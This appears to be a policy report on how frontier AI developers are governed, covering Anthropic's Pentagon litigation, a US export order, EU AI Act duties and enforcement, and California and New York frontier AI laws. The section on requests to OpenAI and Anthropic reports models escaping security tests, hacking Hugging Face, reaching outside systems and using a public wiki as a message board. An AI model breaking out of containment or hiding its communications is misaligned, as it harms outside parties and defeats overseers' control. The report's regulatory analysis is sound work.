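| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
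| Court | District court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Designation now | Set aside | In force |

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and that the government had punished the company for criticising it. Her decision also covered Trump's order to the civilian agencies. The government's explanation had changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. The government later relied on the risk that Anthropic would sabotage a future version, and said that access to a deployed model was not its real concern. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

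The Justice Department had also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's account, the department gave an assurance that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit's majority took a broader view of the risk, holding that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract.

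Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed them to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's explanation because it concerned that term, but his ban on all business with contractors and Trump's order to every agency support Lin's, since they went well beyond what a failed negotiation required. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, not these broader measures.

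Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

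### The order to cut off foreign users

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable was the public version, with limits on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, though the directive had not required this, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

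The directive used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The government gave no public technical explanation. Anthropic said the problem was limited, resembled issues in other companies' models and did not justify withdrawing a product that millions of people used. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government access to future models before public release.

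On its face, the June directive restricted what Anthropic could do with two products and did not affect control of the company. But it also determined which of Anthropic's own employees could use those products, which is close to one of the staffing decisions on CFIUS's list. The reported agreement on early access could have a longer-lasting effect. Seeing a model before release would not give the government the right to forbid the release, but the government could use another export directive to delay a model it dislikes.

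Export controls also worked faster than the threat of losing contracts. In February Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and accept losing the business. In June refusing would have meant defying a legal order, and both models were offline by the next morning. An official assessing effective control should therefore give more weight to the government's power over exports than to its role as a customer.

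### Whether the government should have this leverage

Tsiporah Fried makes the government's case, arguing that terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague and that defining them in a democracy is normally the job of legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier had its own restrictions, an operation might comply with one company's rules and break another's. If the armed forces depended on a model, a company that could withdraw it during a crisis would have something close to a veto over them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

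Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said its restrictions reflected its own values and what Claude could do safely, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Henderson noted that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk a designation.

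The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers. The risk of a sudden shutdown was also small, because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions is more serious, since a military that relies on a model has to trust whoever trains the next one. But that concern applies to every developer, including those that accept all lawful uses.

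The June directive is harder to judge because, without the government's technical reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether this particular flaw warranted such a broad order. Restricting a model that can find and exploit software flaws may well be justified, and officials also worry that Chinese companies could copy American models by training on their answers.

Government leverage over a developer can stop a reckless release, but it makes AI safer only if the officials who hold it want safer AI. In February the government used its power to try to remove restrictions that Anthropic considered necessary for safety, and in June it used its power to withdraw models it considered unsafe.

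### Europe's dependence on Washington

The June directive confirmed European governments' old fear that the US could cut off access to AI models. The order came late on a Friday, and by Saturday morning two of the world's most capable models were unavailable. A French government advisory council on AI called it "the materialization of the kill switch". Days later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners while federal agencies tested it.

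Investment screening offers little protection against losing access to American models. France can stop a foreign buyer from taking over Mistral, but it cannot require an American company to keep serving French customers if the US government forbids it. Tsiporah Fried advises European governments to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure and plan for losing access at short notice. They could spread their work across several suppliers or run models with downloadable weights, such as some of Mistral's, on their own computers. Europe has few leading developers, so these options may mean accepting less capable models.

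Segal warns that the United States could also lose out if it oversteps in its dealings with AI companies, because other countries may come to distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, which gave Washington a reason to lift the restrictions quickly. Americans may keep their access next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

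## What the EU AI Act demands of a developer's management

European governments cannot make an American developer keep serving them, but the EU can set rules for any developer that does. Its AI Act puts duties on whoever places a model on the European market, and they are the same whether a charity, a founder or a group of funds controls the company. The Act has no test of control like the one in merger law and no list of owners like New York's. It requires developers of the largest models to manage the risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes which managers should do it.

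### Finding the provider

The Act calls the responsible party the provider. *Article 3* defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, for example through a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it.

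In a group of companies, which one counts as the provider depends more on what each company does than on who owns it. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer with two founders, a trust and a cloud partner, has a Californian subsidiary that trains its models and an Irish one that signs contracts with European customers. If the parent company orders the training and sells the model under its own name, the parent is the provider. The founders and the trust are not providers, although together they decide most of what the parent does. The cloud company is not a provider either, even if customers reach Larkspur's model through its service. An unsure official could start with the name on the model's terms of use and technical documentation, then ask which company ordered the training. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator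 is usually the provider.

This reasoning suggests that the Act's duties at OpenAI fall on the operating business. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors but probably has no duties of its own under the Act.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, describes this as the exception. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the rule of thumb is whether the further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A bank that trains a model further on its own documents will rarely come close to that amount. A company that does become a provider this way has to document only its own changes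 and training data, not the original developer's.

A developer outside the EU has the same duties as a European one, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before its model goes on sale. Free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from this extra duty. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. The representative has no power over the developer's decisions, but if it thinks the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

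### How much computation brings a model under the rules

Developers of all general-purpose models have some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have more. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Since nobody can measure that directly, both categories depend largely on how many arithmetic operations went into training.

The guidelines set the lower threshold. They normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act itself sets the higher threshold, presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. For most language models, a good estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training text). Three invented models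 show how this works:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose with presumed systemic risk |

Neither threshold is absolute. According to the law firm Weil, a model above the lower threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow job, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it has wide abilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception.

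Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models, which include all the frontier developers, must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them.

### Who answers for risk under the code of practice

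The Act does not specify which executive should manage systemic risk or whether the board must take part. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides this detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and one of its ten commitments concerns management.

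Companies that sign that chapter must assign four kinds of responsibility. They can adapt the arrangement to their own structure, but the code presumes that they have met the commitment if they follow this pattern:

| Responsibility | Who has it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | A smaller company can rely on one board member |
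| Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development | They pass specific tasks to managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | This person cannot also run research or product development |
| Checking that the system works | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | The findings go to the supervisory board or independent body |

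The term "supervisory board" fits European companies that have one board to manage the business and another to oversee the managers. An American company has a single board, so a committee of its outside directors would normally supervise the managers.

The company's leaders must ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. They must also give the staff who assess risk enough independence and set incentives that discourage reckless decisions. Employees should be able to challenge decisions, and the company promises not to retaliate against those who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

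These rules separate the person who monitors risk from the people who want to release the product. They do much less to protect that person from whoever controls the company, because the code sets no conditions on who appoints or dismisses the committee's members. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, could satisfy the commitment on paper with a committee of SpaceX directors chosen by Elon Musk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits the code better because its chair cannot be a director of the business the committee supervises. Anthropic could in theory name its Long-Term Benefit Trust as the independent body, but the trust acts mainly through the directors it elects, so a board committee seems more natural.

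Signatories also send the AI Office documents that the public may never see in full. One is a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must describe how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk, and whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model. After the US export directive of June 2026, a complete framework from Anthropic would presumably have to mention the US government. The company must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It must also send a separate report on each model's risks and its reasons for accepting them, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

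The deadline for a company's first report of a serious incident depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

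When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three chapters. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. A year later, the Commission still described most of the relevant providers as signatories.

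The Act still applies to Meta, which must show that it manages systemic risk adequately. But Meta can choose how it manages that risk, and the Commission would have to find fault with the result rather than point to a broken promise.

### From a question to a fine

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the developer. The Commission says it still prefers these dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

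The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. This could include the minutes of a risk committee, or the names of the people who can stop a release, if these bear on how the company manages systemic risk. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers can reply for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

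If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

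In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules that clarified how much access it can ask for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request everything that the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators try. The rules mention ownership only to keep evaluators independent, so an outside expert who shares owners or managers with a provider may be unsuitable to test a model. They do not cover the provider's own ownership.

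The Commission can then require changes. *Article 93* lets it ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and well-supported concern. The article does not set this condition for a restriction or recall, even though these are more drastic. They only have to be "necessary and appropriate", but a court would expect the Commission to show that they were proportionate.

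A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This resembles OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. If a developer breaks binding commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

The Commission's procedural rules let it temporarily keep a model off the market before an investigation is finished. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act.

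*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act, fails to answer a request, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the breach to impose the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

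Ownership could greatly affect the maximum fine because the article does not specify whether the provider's turnover includes its parent company's. Suppose a developer with €1 billion in sales belongs to a group with €200 billion. The maximum fine would be €30 million based on the developer's own turnover and €6 billion based on the group's. In competition cases, the EU generally counts the whole group's turnover when the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary. If the Commission did the same under the AI Act, it would have to decide who controls the developer.

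These articles do not let the Commission remove a director or change who appoints the board. The Commission could perhaps require better internal supervision to reduce a risk, but it has not yet tried.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Some accounts give 29 August, which is too late. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirming that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date probably comes from one of her LinkedIn posts, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)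 places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, which the Commission did not name. The Commission sent two sets of questions. Euractiv links the figure of 30 to the set on copyright, which went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The other set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models, but how many is not public. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so receiving a request was not in itself a sign of worse conduct.

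The safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what happens to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how developers monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen gave the Act's scientific panel more detail. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

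No published account of the AI Office's questionnaires mentions a question about who in the company is responsible for risk, or whether that person can halt a release. The closest is the question about outsiders' recommendations, since an answer should show who receives the advice and who can reject it. The AI Office may still have asked about these responsibilities, because the full questionnaires are not public and Mätzler reports extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models on their special duties. If a company signed the safety chapter, the AI Office should already have a description of these responsibilities in the company's framework. It would still need evidence that people carry out the responsibilities they are assigned.

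The first requests were "simple" ones, though Mätzler thinks that label understates the work involved. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argued that information requests alone will not enforce the Act, in a comment quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The AI Office may also lack the staff for the harder steps. Agence Europe reported, before the Office's powers took effect, that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

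### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded to further reports about OpenAI's agents by telling developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had still not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

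A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the July incidents, but that the office found these insufficient and sent each company a request for information. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the recipients. The names therefore come from Euronews' reporting, which Constantin had not independently verified.

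Both companies signed the code, so the AI Office can compare the incidents with specific promises. Signatories promise to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should make this comparison. He suggested that they might, for example, require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it had solved the problem. He was less confident about a recall, because a company can say that it has already shut the model down and moved to another.

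### Does the Act cover a model that is not yet on the market?

The companies' best legal defence is that the incidents were tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The Act's definition of a provider also helps the companies, because a developer counts as a provider only if it has placed a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

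The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, including the risk of losing control of a model, runs from the start of the model's main training run until its retirement. The Act's wording partly supports this, since it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is arguable whether that exclusion applies, because the developers meant to keep their models in a closed environment but failed.

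According to the European Commission, an unreleased model can also count as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used such a model to run its customer service in Europe would probably meet this test. One that only tried to make the model hack an imitation network would not, unless perhaps the model escaped and reached Europeans' personal data.

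In May, OpenAI's models also escaped from a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required, which fits the Commission's view that the duties cover testing. OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had this report but would not say when it arrived. A company may file a report out of caution, so it does not concede by filing that the Act required the report. OpenAI's failure to report the May incident also raises the question of whether the Commission can fine a company for omissions before August 2026.

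The Commission has a stronger case when a model later goes on sale in the EU. If a developer's duties began only on release day, it could ignore the dangers of training and still comply, and the reference to risks from development would mean little. The case is weaker for a model that the developer abandons or never offers in Europe, because nobody has placed that model on the European market. Some incidents may not raise this problem, because the exemption for testing before release would not apply if the model was already available in the EU when it broke out of a later test. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available there.

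Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. But even on the Commission's own reading of the Act, its strongest measures concern the European market. The Commission could use an emergency order to stop a developer from launching a dangerous model in the EU if it had some evidence of a breach, but it has no clear power to stop the developer from running the same model in a data centre in Texas.

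## What US state laws and federal proposals demand

The EU AI Act's duties depend on the model and how much computation went into it. American lawmakers have put more weight on the company behind the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

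### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from "thinking" for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and maths but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

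Training operations are also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data or a run that crashed and restarted. States could adopt different counting rules, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. A law could instead cover models based on their dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

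Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than its models' properties. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent reckless decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest regulating any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. The rules could range from regular disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. An intermediate rule might require a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

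A corporate group could stay below a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, so the law would have to define when companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat such companies as one, including the common control tests in banking regulation. They also think that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Their argument is persuasive for subsidiaries with a single parent, but less so for a developer funded by a cloud company that doesn't own a majority of it.

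In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out three limits of regulating organisations. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover.

- Once a developer has published a model's weights, people it has never met can modify and run the model, so there is no single organisation to hold responsible.
- Licences and entry requirements can protect established companies from new competitors.
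- Companies may produce the required paperwork without changing how they make decisions.

Open models are the hardest problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that supervising the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and they admit they have no very good answer. Whether the rules favour incumbents depends on their design. A $1 billion threshold exempts start-ups, whereas a licence required of every developer would cover them too.

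### Which developers California and New York cover

Neither California nor New York adopted the spending threshold. Both states' laws combine a test for the model with a test for the company. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

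Both laws call a company a frontier developer if it has trained or begun to train a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" and has further duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test leaves out a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing. New York's original act would have been more likely to cover it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment narrowed the group of "large" developers by replacing a definition based on computing with the revenue test.

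An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Suppose that an invented lab, Heron, uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its model's original training and 4 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. Both laws count the two stages together, so Heron's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and it is a frontier developer. Its own revenue is only $90 million. Whether it is a large one depends on who is behind it:

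| Who is behind Heron | Revenue that counts | Is Heron a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with control | $90 million | No |
| A group with $60 billion in revenue and 70% of Heron's votes | About $60.1 billion | Yes |
| An entrepreneur with most of the votes in Heron and in a separate $60 billion company | About $60.1 billion | Yes |
| A $60 billion group with 30% of the votes, a veto over the budget and a contract to supply all of Heron's computing power | Unclear | Depends on what "control" means |

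CFIUS and the European Commission would probably both treat the budget veto in the last row as control. The two state laws do not define control, but their definition of an affiliate closely follows one in federal securities rules. Those rules describe control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. If a court borrowed that description, the group's lawyers could argue that a veto lets the group block Heron's plans but not direct them.

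A real case resembles the third row. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 and classed OpenAI as large and xAI as not large. The xAI classification is hard to reconcile with the rule on affiliates. SpaceX later said that it and xAI were under common control at the time, and SpaceX alone earned far more than $500 million a year.

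According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered, which is difficult when coverage depends on unpublished training figures.

### What developers must publish and report

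Every frontier developer in the two states must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It must also not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which both laws define as the risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm caused in specified ways, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

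A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the model's weights, the use of outside assessors and "internal governance practices". The laws do not specify those practices, whereas the EU's code of practice describes a committee, responsible executives and internal audit. A Californian developer could satisfy the wording by briefly describing whatever arrangement its management prefers.

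If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives outsiders some warning when a company weakens its internal controls, but only if the framework mentioned those controls. A company that never described its safety committee in its framework could abolish the committee without publishing anything under these laws.

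Large developers must normally also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These duties apply whether or not the model is on the market, a question that has complicated the EU's response to incidents during testing.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models would probably not qualify unless a model had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

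| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
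| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |
| Filing of owners' names | No | Yes |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers therefore have reporting duties but face no comparable fine for ignoring them. Even the fines for large developers are modest compared with the EU's. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $1.5 billion under the EU AI Act.

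#### Who hears from the whistleblowers

California protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. They must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not see the report that accuses them.

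Directors who receive such warnings cannot easily claim later that management did not inform them. But SB 53 does not give everyone with power over a developer the right to see the reports. At Anthropic, for instance, the trust elects most of the directors, but the trustees are neither officers nor directors, so they would have to learn of the reports in some other way.

LawAI welcomes the quarterly reports but finds gaps elsewhere. Contractors have no protection, though developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a lawsuit by the employee is the better deterrent. If the employee shows that making the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

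The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general employment law already protects whistleblowers. LawAI notes that this law covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law, so in those respects it is broader than California's.

#### What New York will learn about owners

The New York General Business Law requires large developers to disclose their owners in a filing. A private company must name anyone who holds at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only current holders of at least 50%. Developers must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if there is a material change. The penalty for a missing or false filing accrues daily and adds up to $365,000 a year.

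This works best for an ordinary private company. While OpenAI remains private, it would have to name the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft if both still hold 5% or more. After a stock market listing, it could leave out both. Anthropic is already listed, and probably nobody owns half of it, so its filing could be blank even though its founders and its trust have power over it.

Elon Musk has a large majority of SpaceX's votes but probably no more than about half of its equity. The section refers to a beneficial "interest" without specifying whether that means votes or equity, so his name might or might not appear once SpaceX is listed.

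New York's new office could fix much of this without new legislation. The filing must contain all the information the office requires, so the office could ask who appoints directors, who can remove them and who holds vetoes. The Department of Financial Services already has experience with such questions from reviewing people who want to take control of a bank or insurer in New York. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the section does not clearly require it to publish their owners' names.

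### What published frameworks reveal about governance

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks in December 2025 for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

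Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
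| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research. Banks have had governance roles such as risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI.

The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which left it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

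These are scores for documents. A company may have a capable risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a well-written framework that describes a committee nobody listens to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality. An official could still use a low score to decide what to ask about.

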